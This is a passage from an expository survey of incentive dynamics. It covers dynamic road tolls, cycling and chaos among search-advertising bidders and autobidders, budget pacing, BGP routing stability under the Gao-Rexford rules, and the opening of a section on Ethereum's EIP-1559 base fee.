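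Tolls can also adjust faster than drivers change their route preferences. *Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls* (2018) lets the toll on each road respond to its current flow while drivers revise their preferences, and proves that traffic stabilises around the social optimum. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) uses slowly changing tolls in a network with random arrivals and departures, and finds that they eventually induce the efficient load. Drivers may find slow tolls easier to live with because they can plan around them.

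Strict separation is partly a convenience for the proofs. In the two-road example, tolls and traffic that start near the optimum converge at any fixed ratio of speeds, as long as both steps are small enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, proved convergence for a broader class of games in which the designer and the agents each take one step per round. The designer follows the slope of its own objective, using the agents' current strategies to estimate how the equilibrium would respond to a change in incentives. The relative step sizes still matter, and the designer needs to know much more about the agents' payoffs than it would to set the harm-based toll.

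After a long period of calm, a toll whose step size has shrunk almost to zero will barely react to a new bridge or a lasting rise in traffic. An operator who wants the toll to follow such changes has to stop the step size from shrinking toward zero. The theorem of Maheshwari and colleagues then no longer applies, and the operator has to find a step size that makes the toll responsive without causing swings. Ethereum's transaction fee poses the same problem.

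## Search advertising auctions and automated bidders

A search engine changes what advertisers pay by choosing the payment rule of its auctions, much as a road operator changes what drivers pay by setting a toll. In the early 2000s, search engines replaced one such rule after bidding software had begun to make prices rise and fall in cycles.

### Why no bid was stable

In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and then bought by Yahoo, began to auction the advertising slots shown with search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword. The highest bidder got the top slot, the next got the second slot, and each paid its own bid whenever a user clicked its advertisement. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

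Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, show the problem in an example with two slots and three advertisers. The top slot brings 200 clicks an hour and the second brings 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser 1, $4 to advertiser 2 and $2 to advertiser 3. Suppose advertiser 3 bids its full $2.

- Advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, and earns 100 × (4 − 2.01) = $199 an hour.
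- Advertiser 1 bids $2.02, because it need not pay more than that for the top slot.
- Advertiser 2 could now take the top slot for $2.03 and earn 200 × (4 − 2.03) = $394, so it raises its bid.
- Advertiser 1 answers with $2.04, and the climb continues.

The climb ends when advertiser 1 bids $3.00. Advertiser 2 would have to bid $3.01 to regain the top slot and would earn $198 there, so it goes back to $2.01 and earns $199. Advertiser 1 is now paying almost a dollar more than it needs to, so it cuts its bid to $2.02, and the climb starts again.

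No other set of bids is stable either. A winner that bids more than a cent above the advertiser below it is wasting money. But if the top two bids are only a cent apart, the advertiser in the second slot can double its clicks by bidding two cents more.

If every bid in this cycle lasts equally long, the search engine collects about $750 an hour. Advertiser 2 holds the top slot about half the time, although advertiser 1 values the extra clicks far more, and this lowers the total value of the clicks from $2,400 an hour to about $2,100. Revenue can fall further if one advertiser reacts faster than the others. If advertiser 1 has a robot that reacts at once, while the other two change their bids once a day, advertiser 2 knows that the robot will outbid it almost immediately. It therefore stays at $2.01, and the search engine never gets more than $2.02 a click, even if clicks were worth far more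 to advertisers 1 and 2.

### What Overture's records show

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, obtained every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003. Bids for most keywords, in most periods, followed this sawtooth pattern of gradual rises and sudden drops.

Some advertisers used bidding software that Overture supplied. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to get the highest slot it could within that limit. It also lowered the bid when the advertiser could pay less without losing a position. When two programs following these rules competed, they outbid each other until one reached its limit. That program could no longer win the top slot, so it cut its bid to a cent above the third-placed advertiser's, and the other program then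 lowered its bid too.

Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what the cycles had cost Overture by comparing its revenue with what it would have earned under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which advertisers do best by bidding their true values. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for that week. They also assumed that click rates fall at the same pace down every results page, with an advertisement in second place 77.7% as likely to attract a click as one in first. Estimated VCG revenue was 7% to 9% higher than Overture's actual revenue for popular keywords, those with at least ten bidders on average, but 24% to 34% lower across all keywords.

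The headline loss therefore applies only to the busiest markets. Edelman and Ostrovsky defend focusing on these markets because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing. Their method also understates VCG revenue in all markets, because an advertiser's highest bid may be less than its true value. So the low figure for ordinary keywords is weak evidence that VCG would have reduced revenue there, but it does not support the idea that cycling was costing Overture money on most of what it sold.

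They also considered letting advertisers change their bids only a few times a day. They doubted that this would end the strategic bidding and warned that it could stop advertisers from responding to real changes in demand or even make collusion easier.

### Paying the next bid

Google had already chosen another remedy. In February 2002 it introduced the generalized second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below it, plus a minimum increment of about a cent. Overture later adopted the same principle. (Google also weights bids by the quality of the advertisement, which does not affect the argument here.)

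Under this rule, advertiser 1 pays $4 a click if advertiser 2 bids $4, whether its own bid is $10 or $4.01. Lowering a bid saves money only if the advertiser loses its slot. The programs at Overture restarted the cycle each time they cut a bid to save money, and the new rule removed that saving.

If the three advertisers bid their true values, advertiser 1 now pays $4 for each of 200 clicks and advertiser 2 pays $2 for each of 100, for a total of $1,000 an hour. None of them can gain by changing its bid.

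A VCG auction would rank the advertisers the same way but charge each one for the harm it does to the others, much as a marginal-cost toll charges a driver for delaying other drivers. Without advertiser 1, advertiser 2 would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and advertiser 3 would gain 100 clicks worth $2 each. Advertiser 1 therefore pays $400 + $200 = $600, compared with $800 under the generalized second-price rule for the same bids. Advertiser 2 pays $200 under both rules.

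The generalized second-price auction and VCG are identical when there is only one slot. With several slots, only VCG makes truthful bidding the best choice whatever the others do. Edelman and colleagues show this by changing the number of clicks the second slot brings in the example from 100 to 199. Under the generalized second-price rule, truthful bidding earns advertiser 1 (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, where it gets one fewer click but pays $2 per click instead of $4, and earns (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592.

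Even so, the generalized second-price auction has an equilibrium with the same payments as VCG. In the original example, the bids there are $10, $3 and $2. At $3 a click for the top slot, advertiser 2 would earn $200 an hour in either slot, so it would gain nothing by swapping with advertiser 1. Advertiser 2 also stopped raising its bid at $3 in the first-price auction. Edelman and colleagues proved that if advertisers settle where nobody would want to swap places with the advertiser above, the search engine earns at least as much as under VCG. They suggest that search engines did not adopt VCG because it is hard to explain to advertisers, would collect less until advertisers learned to raise their bids, and had an uncertain long-run effect on revenue.

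### Cycles under the new rule

When advertisers pay the bid just below their own, they have little reason to lower their bids but may have a reason to raise them. Suppose advertiser 1 bids $10 and advertiser 3 bids $2. Advertiser 2 pays $2 a click for any bid between those two, but its bid sets the price advertiser 1 pays. Advertiser 2 can raise its bid to almost $6 before advertiser 1 would prefer the second slot. Marketers call this bid jamming. It costs the lower bidder nothing, and it may exhaust a rival's daily budget and leave the top slot cheap for the rest of the day.

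Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, built this motive into a model in which two advertisers take turns changing their bids and, between equally profitable bids, prefer the one that costs the rival more. They outbid each other until the advertiser that values clicks less gives up the top slot and bids a cent below the leader, which then has to pay almost its full bid. If the leader values clicks much more than its rival does, it keeps the top slot at that price and the bids stay where they are. If their values are close, the leader drops to the minimum bid and the two start outbidding each other again. Cycles are also less likely when the slots bring similar numbers of clicks, because the top slot then offers less advantage.

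Zhang and Feng then examined one keyword on the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used a second-price rule, from April to July 2009. Bids rose and collapsed much as they had for a keyword on Yahoo's first-price system in 2002, and the median time between bid changes was one hour. This is direct evidence of cycles under second-price rules, but it covers only one keyword, and the data include bids only when somebody clicked. Zhang and Feng do not treat it as proof of their model.

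Evidence from more keywords is less direct. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the advertisements for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for twelve days in 2005, when both used second-price rules. The top advertisement typically kept its place for 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites advertising on the keyword "mesothelioma" repeatedly replaced each other at the top within a few hours, but one travel company held the top place for "car rent" throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky could see only rankings, so they could not rule out technical causes, though it seems unlikely that the value of a click changed every quarter of an hour. *The Effects of Bid Pulsing on Keyword Performance in Search Engines* finds that companies that pulsed their bids under the generalized second-price rule got more clicks at a lower average bid, which suggests a motive for some of this movement.

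In a 2006 analysis of Google's auction data, which Edelman and colleagues cite, Hal Varian found that the resting points described above matched observed prices reasonably well. This evidence of stability is consistent with the earlier findings, because prices can be close to an equilibrium on average while the order of the advertisers keeps changing. The new rule probably removed one cause of cycling and left others in place.

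### When bidders want something else

The case for second-price rules also assumes that bidders want to maximize the value of their clicks minus their cost. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, learning agents with that aim converged under both first-price and second-price rules, but many advertisers now give their software a different aim.

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the products that advertising platforms offer. An advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $2 each, and an autobidder turns this instruction into a bid for every advertising opportunity. With this kind of instruction, called a return-on-spend target, the program maximises the total value it wins, provided that the value is at least some multiple of what it spends. If each sale is valued at $2, total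 value must be at least total spending. Advertisers like such targets partly because they can check them by looking at what they spent and what they sold, whereas they can't easily tell whether a program has maximised profit.

Autobidders commonly scale all their bids by one number, the bid multiplier. If a sale is worth $2 and a click has a 10% chance of leading to one, the click is worth $0.20, and an autobidder with a multiplier of 1.5 bids $0.30.

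It makes sense for this kind of program to bid more than a click is worth, although that would be a mistake for a profit-maximiser in an ordinary second-price auction. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which truthful bids win two items worth 8 in total for a price of 7. With a multiplier of 7/6, the program also wins a third item, worth 7, for a price of 8. The profit on the first two items covers the loss on the third, so the program pays 15 for items worth 15. This still meets the target and wins almost twice as much value.

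The program finds its multiplier by feedback. Let its slack be the value it wins minus what it pays. It raises the multiplier when the slack is positive and lowers it when the slack is negative. Paes Leme and colleagues study the simplest version, in continuous time:

rate of change of multiplier = slack.

If the multiplier always stays below some level B, the total slack after time T is at least −B, so the program misses its target by at most B/T on average. Each advertiser then meets its target in the long run even if the multipliers never settle, just as the matching-pennies players' strategies had the right averages while they circled.

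Paes Leme and colleagues proved that bounded multipliers always settle when there are two bidders and many small items, though the starting point may determine where. With three bidders, the multipliers may not settle. In their example, each bidder wins one item and sets the price of an item that another bidder wins. When bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and has to bid less. That makes bidder 3's item cheaper, so bidder 3 bids more and raises bidder 1's price. Bidder 1 then has to lower its multiplier, and the same sequence follows with each change in the opposite direction. In simulations, the three multipliers reached the same repeating cycle from every starting point shown. A ring of four bidders settled with high and low multipliers alternating around the ring. A ring of five, which can't alternate that way, cycled.

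In a simulation by Paes Leme and colleagues, nine bidders in three linked groups behaved quasiperiodically. Such motion combines two rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio, so it never exactly repeats, but an observer who has measured the rhythms can still forecast it. Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that designers can build an autobidding market to reproduce the behaviour of any linear dynamical system, including quasiperiodic ones, over a finite period.

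The payment rule also affects whether autobidders converge, but here first-price payment can help, unlike at Overture. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated auctions in which the winner pays a blend of its own bid and the second-highest bid. In one market that cycled under second-price rules, the multipliers settled once the weight on the second-highest bid fell below about 85%. They also proved that under a first-price rule with many small items, every multiplier converges to 1, whatever the structure of the market. An autobidder that pays its own bid breaks even at a multiplier of exactly 1 regardless of what its rivals do, so a change in one bidder's multiplier doesn't cause the others to change theirs.

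First-price rules, which kept Overture's bidders changing their bids, would therefore lead these autobidders to settle on stable bids. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, five years before this result appeared. The result assumes that each autobidder scales all its bids by one number, which is generally not its best strategy under first-price rules. An advertiser with better software could bid lower where competition is weak, which would give its rivals a reason to change their bids again.

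### From cycles to chaos

Quasiperiodic markets are complicated but predictable. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidders following the same feedback rule under second-price auctions can instead behave chaotically. They built a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current are a standard example of chaos.

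The circuit has three changing quantities, and each becomes the multiplier of one autobidder. The main difficulty is that autobidders mostly push each other down, since a higher bid from one raises the price for another, while in the circuit some quantities push each other up. Anagnostides and colleagues solved this by adding mirror bidders. If m is the multiplier of the original bidder and n that of its mirror, they choose the items and prices so that

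rate of change of n = λ(3 − m − n).

n falls when it is above 3 − m and rises when it is below. With a large λ, n follows 3 − m closely, so the mirror goes down as the original goes up. If the mirror pushes a third bidder down, the original in effect pushes that bidder up. The circuit also contains one nonlinear component, which Anagnostides and colleagues reproduced with a large set of items whose reserve prices (the lowest prices the seller accepts) are carefully spread.

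They proved that the multipliers' rates of change can match the circuit's arbitrarily closely. Matching the rates does not guarantee matching behaviour, so they also tested the resulting market numerically. With λ = 100, small differences between two starting points doubled about every five units of time. The market also appeared to satisfy a geometric condition from a 1997 proof that the circuit is chaotic, though only for a considerably larger λ. They did not run the error-controlled arithmetic needed to prove that the condition holds, so the evidence that the market is chaotic is strong but only numerical.

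This kind of chaos comes from who competes with whom, and at what prices. Smaller steps would not eliminate it, because the model already adjusts continuously.

For programs that update in separate steps, Anagnostides and colleagues have a full proof, and the market is tiny. Two autobidders compete for two items. Each values its favourite at 2 and the other item at 1. If both start with the same multiplier m, each wins its favourite at a price of m, so its slack is 2 − m. Let each program multiply its multiplier by exp(h × slack) after every round, where h is the step size. The update is then

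m → m·exp(h(2 − m)).

The resting point is m = 2, and it is stable only if h is below 1. At h = 1.1, the multipliers alternate between roughly 1 and 3. At h = 1.5, multipliers that start at 1.5 move to about 3.18, 0.54, 4.83 and then 0.07, and simulations show no repeating pattern. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the market has Li–Yorke chaos when h is at least ln 5 (about 1.61). Overshooting drivers can produce the same kind of chaos on two roads.

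This example is more fragile than the circuit. It needs large steps and two bidders that start with exactly the same multiplier. If one multiplier is slightly higher, that bidder faces the lower price, so it has more slack and its multiplier moves further ahead. Chaos also disappears if the programs never use a multiplier below 1, a sensible restriction because bidding below value only forgoes profitable items. At h = 1.5, the multipliers then alternate between 1 and about 4.48. But each bidder now pays 2.74 on average for an item worth 2, so it misses its target by a wide margin, whereas the chaotic version met the target on average.

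Another of their examples avoids the problem of equal starts because it has only one autobidder, which faces items with evenly spread reserve prices. If the autobidder adjusts its multiplier by h times its slack, its behaviour follows the logistic map, a standard model of chaos. It settles if h is below 2. With large enough steps it becomes chaotic, and both the value it wins and the amount it pays fall well below their equilibrium levels. In the two-bidder market, by contrast, average revenue and welfare were the same with chaos as without it. Chaos always prevents long-range forecasting, but whether it also reduces value depends on the market.

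Both papers study constructed markets and use no records from a live one. The items have fixed values, the bidding programs forecast perfectly what each bid will win, and researchers chose the links between bidders to produce the behaviour they were looking for. The cycles observed at Overture and Baidu came from advertisers competing for a few slots for one keyword, and the records give no evidence that they were pursuing return-on-spend targets. Chaos would also be hard to identify in a real autobidding market, because demand changes by the hour and irregular multipliers might be tracking those changes. The constructed markets do establish that a platform can't assume its autobidders will settle just because each follows a simple and sensible rule.

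### Good outcomes without convergence

A platform might not need bidding programs to converge. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what can be guaranteed about the outcome if the bids never do. Their programs have budgets instead of return targets. Each program bids its value for an item divided by 1 + μ, where μ starts at zero. It raises μ after a round in which it spends more than its per-round budget and lowers μ, but never below zero, after a round in which it spends less.

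Gaitonde and colleagues measured the outcome by liquid welfare, which counts, for each advertiser, the smaller of the value it won and its budget. An advertiser with a budget of $100 that wins clicks worth $150 adds $100, because that is the most it could have paid. They proved that if every advertiser uses this rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best any allocation could achieve, minus an amount per round that shrinks towards zero as the auctions continue. The result covers first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions. Advertisers' values may be correlated with each other in any way, but each round's values must come from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds.

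Here is a rough argument for the half. While μ is above zero, an advertiser spends on average at the full rate its budget allows, so it already contributes as much as it can to liquid welfare. While μ is zero, it bids its full value, so if it loses an item, the winner pays at least that much. The auction's revenue therefore covers the value these advertisers miss. Revenue can't exceed liquid welfare, because nobody pays more than its value or its budget. The best possible welfare is therefore at most the welfare achieved plus the revenue, and so at most twice the welfare achieved.

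Even when a second-price auction market reaches equilibrium, it is guaranteed only about half of the best liquid welfare, because the worst equilibria achieve no more than that. Equilibria can also be hard to reach. In the worst case, computing one for budget-limited bidders in second-price auctions is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets (2026)* models a market with a very large number of varied items and derives conditions on competition under which the equilibrium is unique and simple budget-pacing programs converge to it.

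Aggarwal and colleagues report that Brendan Lucier and others extended the half-welfare guarantee to autobidders with both budgets and return-on-spend targets. These autobidders are similar to the ones that can behave chaotically, so the same kind of software can produce decent total value without allowing reliable long-range price forecasts. Advertisers planning next month's campaign still have reason to care about the lack of reliable forecasts.

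The guarantee also depends on which learning rule the advertisers use. Gaitonde and colleagues show that when advertisers have budgets, low regret for each one does not by itself ensure any fixed share of the best liquid welfare. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, they replaced their own rule with Adam, a popular optimisation method. Individual advertisers' regret shrank faster, but total liquid welfare was lower. An advertiser choosing its own software could therefore reasonably pick a rule that is worse for the market as a whole.

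A platform that supplies all the autobidders can install the rule with the guarantee, but it has less control when advertisers use software from other companies. Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos proved in 2023 that in first-price auctions, liquid welfare still reaches about 41% of the best possible when the programs differ, provided that each program does as well as the best fixed multiplier would have done in hindsight. Nobody yet knows how to build a budget-limited program that meets this standard whatever its rivals do.

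## Internet routing and limits on what networks may prefer

Nobody runs the whole Internet, so nobody can change every network's payoffs the way a road operator can with a toll or a search engine can with a new payment rule. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of independently owned networks, including those of Internet providers, universities and content companies, and each decides where to send its traffic. Their choices can cycle, much as the bids at Overture did. The usual remedy is to limit which preferences the networks may act on, without changing their payoffs.

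### Choosing a route as a best response

Networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which handles each destination separately. The destination announces itself to its neighbours. A neighbour that accepts this route adds its own name to the front and may announce the longer route to its other neighbours, which do the same. Every announcement lists all the networks along the way, so a network can discard any route that already includes that network. Each network picks the route it ranks highest among those offered. Operators may rank routes however they like, and their ranking takes priority over a route's length.

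*Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015) treats internet routing as a game. Each network is a player, its action is the route it uses, and its ranking of routes supplies its payoffs. Whenever a network updates, it plays a best response by picking the best route given what its neighbours are using. A stable routing, in which no network would change its route, is a pure Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not guarantee that one exists, because the theorem relies on mixed strategies and each network here picks a single route.

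### Three networks that never settle

*Stable Paths Problem*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes a "bad gadget" of three networks around one destination. Each has a direct link to the destination, but network 1 prefers to go through 2, 2 through 3, and 3 through 1. Each network accepts only these two routes, so it can go through its neighbour only while that neighbour uses its direct link. In one possible run, all three start with direct routes and update one at a time.

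| Update | Who updates | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | 1 | via 2 | direct | direct |
| 2 | 2 | via 2 (no longer on offer) | via 3 | direct |
| 3 | 1 | direct | via 3 | direct |
| 4 | 3 | direct | via 3 (no longer on offer) | via 1 |
| 5 | 2 | direct | direct | via 1 |
| 6 | 1 | via 2 | direct | via 1 (no longer on offer) |
| 7 | 3 | via 2 | direct | direct |

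The routes after update 7 are the same as after update 1, so the networks can repeat these six changes forever.

Different timing would not help, because no stable routing exists for these three networks. In a stable routing, each network would go direct exactly when the next one in the ring does not. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. With four, every second network could go direct and the routes would be stable. Rings of autobidders showed the same difference between odd and even sizes.

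### Dispute wheels

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, identified the pattern of preferences behind such cycles and called it a dispute wheel. It is a ring of networks u₁, …, u_k. Each network u_i has an acceptable route Q_i to the destination (a spoke of the wheel) and a path R_i to the next network in the ring (part of the rim). Each u_i also accepts the route that follows R_i and then the next network's spoke, and ranks it at least as high as Q_i. In the bad gadget, the spokes are the three direct links.

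Griffin and colleagues proved that if the networks' preferences contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable routing, and the networks reach it whatever the timing of their messages. *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing*, by Sami, Schapira and Zohar, gives a short proof in which the networks settle on their routes one after another.

If there is no dispute wheel, some network ranks its direct link to the destination above every other route. A search for such a network can start anywhere. At each step, it follows the current network's highest-ranked route and moves to the last network on that route before the destination. Because there are finitely many networks, the search eventually repeats. If it keeps returning to a single network, that network ranks its direct link highest. If it cycles through several, each of them prefers a route ending with the next one's direct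 link to using its own, and together they form a dispute wheel. Without a wheel, the search therefore ends at a network that ranks its direct link highest, and this network selects that link once the destination has announced itself and never switches.

The same argument then applies to the remaining networks, restricted to routes that agree with the settled networks' choices. A phase is long enough for every network to hear from all its neighbours and then update. At least one more network settles in each phase, so all n networks settle within n phases.

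This guarantee survives broken links, because removing a link cannot create a dispute wheel. Having a stable routing is a weaker property. Griffin and colleagues give an example of a network that has exactly one stable routing but can never settle after a single link fails.

If every network prefers shorter routes, no wheel can exist. In a wheel, each rim path plus the next spoke would have to be no longer than the network's own spoke. Adding these inequalities around the ring cancels the spokes and leaves a rim of total length zero or less, which is impossible. A potential function rules out cycles by the same kind of addition. But requiring every network to prefer the shortest route would take away most of the freedom that BGP gives operators, and many preferences that ignore length are also free of wheels.

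Checking every operator's preferences centrally is impractical. Operators often treat their preferences as trade secrets, and even with full information, deciding whether a stable routing exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Operators therefore need rules that each can follow without seeing the others' preferences.

### Rules based on who pays whom

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found such rules in the contracts between networks. Most links are one of two types. In the first, a customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the Internet. In the second, two peers carry traffic between their respective customers for free. A customer route is one whose next step is a customer, and peer and provider routes are defined the same way. The rules are as follows.

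- *Preference:* a network prefers any customer route to any peer or provider route.
- *Export:* a network announces its customer routes to everyone, but announces peer and provider routes only to its customers.
- *Hierarchy:* no network is its own provider, even through a chain of other providers.

Within each class, operators can rank routes as they wish.

If the destination in the bad gadget is a customer of all three networks, network 1 may prefer the detour through 2 only if 2 is also its customer. By the same rule, 2 may prefer its detour only if 3 is its customer, and 3 only if 1 is its customer. If all three preferred their detours, network 1 would be an indirect provider of itself, which the hierarchy rule forbids. At least one of them must therefore prefer its direct link, which ends the cycle.

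### Up the hierarchy, then down

Gao and Rexford's proof uses who pays whom to find an order in which networks settle. For example, the destination might be a university that buys access from a regional provider, which buys access from a national carrier. That carrier peers with a second carrier, which sells access to a bank.

The proof starts at the university and works upward, taking customers before their providers. When it reaches a network, each of that network's customers either has settled on a customer route or has none. The export rule prevents a customer without a customer route from announcing anything to its provider. The set of customer routes available to the network is therefore fixed, and if there are any, the network picks the best one. Under the preference rule, no later route from a peer or provider can make it switch. In the example, the regional provider settles first,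 followed by the first carrier.

The networks that have no customer route then settle in order down the hierarchy, providers before their customers. When a network chooses, its providers have already settled, and its peers have either settled on customer routes or have only routes that the export rule stops them from announcing to it, so its choice is also final. The second carrier settles on the route through its peer, and the bank then settles on the route through the second carrier.

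Networks don't have to update in this order to reach the same routing, as long as they all keep updating. Once the university has announced itself, the regional provider will settle at its next update, whenever that comes, and each later network will settle after those it depends on.

Routes also usually settle quickly. Sami and colleagues assume that networks also prefer peers to providers, and prove that routes then settle within 2α + 2 phases, where α is the length of the longest chain of customers and providers. They estimate that α is around five for the Internet, which gives a limit of about 12 phases. In an artificial example with a very long chain, convergence can still take as many phases as there are networks.

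### Compliance without a regulator

Operators mostly have a financial reason to follow the guidelines already. A network earns revenue when it sends traffic through a customer and pays when it sends traffic through a provider. If it passed one peer's routes to another, it would carry traffic between them without being paid. A national carrier also has little reason to buy access from a city network that is, directly or indirectly, its own customer. The contracts between networks therefore already include the payments that a toll designer would have to introduce. Gao and Rexford suggested that these incentives might explain why the Internet had not yet suffered from routes that never settle.

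*A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*, by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, collected 97 usable responses from network operators in the autumn of 2011. One operator confirmed the motive, preferring customer routes "because they pay us". Among the 76 respondents that carried traffic for other networks, 87% followed the preference rule, and 68% followed the export rule as well. The respondents were volunteers from operators' mailing lists, and some may have misread "peer" as any neighbour, which would exaggerate violations of the export rule.

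Those who broke the export rule gave reasons such as mutual backup and giving neighbours good paths to Google's and Akamai's servers. Shao and Gao describe other motives in *Policy-rich interdomain routing with local coordination*. The University of Massachusetts network might want to reach its Amherst campus through a peer when the direct link is congested, even though the campus is its customer. The University of Vermont might want to share its access to Internet2, a fast research network, with nearby Middlebury College. The export rule forbids this because Internet2 is the university's provider and Middlebury is its peer. Companies that own several networks, such as Amazon, may also want those networks to share all their routes.

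Compliance appears to have fallen. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2003 study that had found over 99% of routes consistent with the standard model. In 2023, the average was 83%, ranging from 39% to 99% across networks. But the researchers could obtain the necessary settings from only ten networks, and their test was stricter than the convergence proof requires, because routes passed only if networks ranked customers above peers and peers above providers. Swisscom gave peers and providers equal preference, so only 44% of its routes passed, although the proof holds however a network ranks those two groups.

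Comcast's case is less clear because it gave customers and peers equal preference, which Gao and Rexford allow only under an extra condition. If one merges networks that peer with each other, directly or through other peers, into groups, the hierarchy of groups must still contain no cycle. That condition gets harder to meet as peering spreads, and Kastanakis and colleagues report that peer links grew from 13% of known links in 1998 to 69% in 2023.

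In *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (2015), Anwar, Niaz and colleagues traced traffic to popular content providers and found that the usual model failed to predict 34% of routing decisions. Their model also assumed that networks choose the shortest route within the preferred class, which the guidelines do not require. Only about 8% of decisions used a route that was neither in the preferred class nor the shortest. Some of the other failed predictions reflected special treatment of particular destinations or mistakes in the researchers' map of who pays whom.

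Some variety in how networks rank routes is harmless. Luckie, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *R&E Routing Policy* that equal preference for research-network and commercial routes was rare, at about 8–9%. The guidelines allow any ranking of the two routes if both come from providers, as they do for Vermont.

None of these figures measures how often routes oscillate. A single network that breaks the rules does not create a dispute wheel, which requires conflicting preferences all the way around a ring of networks. Given these figures, however, operators can no longer rely on nearly everyone following the guidelines to guarantee convergence.

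### What guaranteed stability costs

Sami and colleagues proved in 2009 that weaker rules allowing several stable routings cannot guarantee convergence. If interconnected networks have two stable routings, some timing of updates makes their routes oscillate forever, even though every network keeps updating and every message eventually gets through.

Two networks can fail to settle on routes even when stable choices exist. For example, each may have a direct link to the destination but prefer to go through the other. The routes are stable if one network goes direct and the other goes through it. But if both start direct and always update at the same time, both switch to going through the other. Neither is then using its direct link, so the preferred routes are no longer available and both switch back, repeating the cycle.

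The general proof starts from the assumption that the networks always settle eventually. A state is decided if every timing from there leads to the same stable routing, and undecided otherwise. The state before the destination announces itself is undecided, because a suitable timing can build either routing link by link. The proof shows that any given update can happen, perhaps after a delay, without making the state decided.

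Suppose some update, A, would commit the networks to a single routing whenever it happened. If it happened now, it would commit them to, say, the red routing. Because the current state is undecided, some series of other updates leads towards a different routing, say the blue one. That series must include an update, B, such that doing A just before B commits the networks to red, while doing A just after B commits them to blue. But A and B lead to the same state in either order, if necessary after repeating one of them, and that state cannot be committed to both routings. No such A can therefore exist, so every network can keep updating while the outcome stays undecided forever, which contradicts the assumption that the networks always settle.

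Jaggard and colleagues extended the theorem to any game that has at least two pure equilibria and always gives each player a single best response. For example, if two firms choosing between standards A and B start on different standards and always switch at the same moment, they swap standards forever, even though their game has a potential function. The result also covers other rules that use only limited recent history and ignore the player's own past actions.

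The theorem shows that oscillation is possible, not that it is likely. In the two-network example, the cycle ends as soon as one network updates alone. A rule that gives weight to a player's own current choice can also fall outside the theorem. About three-quarters of the operators who answered Gill and colleagues' question on this point had routers that break some ties in favour of the oldest route. Several thought this made routing more stable, but Gill and colleagues consider its effect poorly understood.

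An operator who wants convergence under every timing therefore has to exclude all combinations of preferences that allow two stable routings. This is not sufficient, because Griffin and colleagues found a case with a single stable routing in which the networks can still oscillate. BGP is an uncoupled procedure, and restricting preferences confines it to a family of games in which such a procedure works. But the restrictions prevent some networks from acting on legitimate preferences, such as avoiding a congested link to a customer.

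Networks can regain some of this freedom by coordinating. Gao and Rexford allow backup routes that break the normal export rule, provided that networks label them and rank them below all others. Shao and Gao go further and let a network prefer chosen peers to its customers, provided that the links from each network to its customers and those preferred peers never form a cycle. The University of Massachusetts could then use the neighbouring Five Colleges network to avoid its congested link, but it would first have to make sure that Five Colleges was not doing the same in return.

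## Ethereum's transaction fee and the size of each adjustment

Network operators can ignore the routing guidelines, and more of them now do, but users of Ethereum, a public blockchain, must pay at least a minimum fee. Ethereum's software sets this fee for each block of transactions by a fixed formula, and the computers that run the network reject any block that doesn't follow it. The designers had to decide how much the fee should change after each block.

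### What the base fee is for

Ethereum's users send transactions to transfer its currency, ether, or to run programs stored on the blockchain. Many of these users are programs, such as trading bots and services that publish prices at fixed intervals. A unit called gas measures the computing work that a transaction requires. About every 12 seconds, one computer adds a new block, which all the others have to process. The protocol limits the gas in each block so that ordinary machines can keep up.

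Until August 2021, users competed for this limited space in a first-price auction, much as advertisers did at Overture. In *EIP 1559*, the proposal that replaced the auction, Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019) objected that fees of around 2 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas sometimes rose to 20–50 gwei and once passed 200, though the burden of one more transaction on the network had hardly changed. Ethereum couldn't safely copy Google's second-price rule, because the computer that assembles a block also runs the auction, and its owner could add fake transactions to raise the price for everyone else.

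Under EIP-1559, every transaction pays the same base fee per unit of gas. Users state the most they will pay and can add a tip for the block's producer. The protocol destroys the base fee, so producers don't profit from pushing it up. A block can hold up to twice a target amount of gas, and after each block the fee changes as follows:

new fee = old fee × (1 + d × (gas used − target) / target), with d = 1/8.

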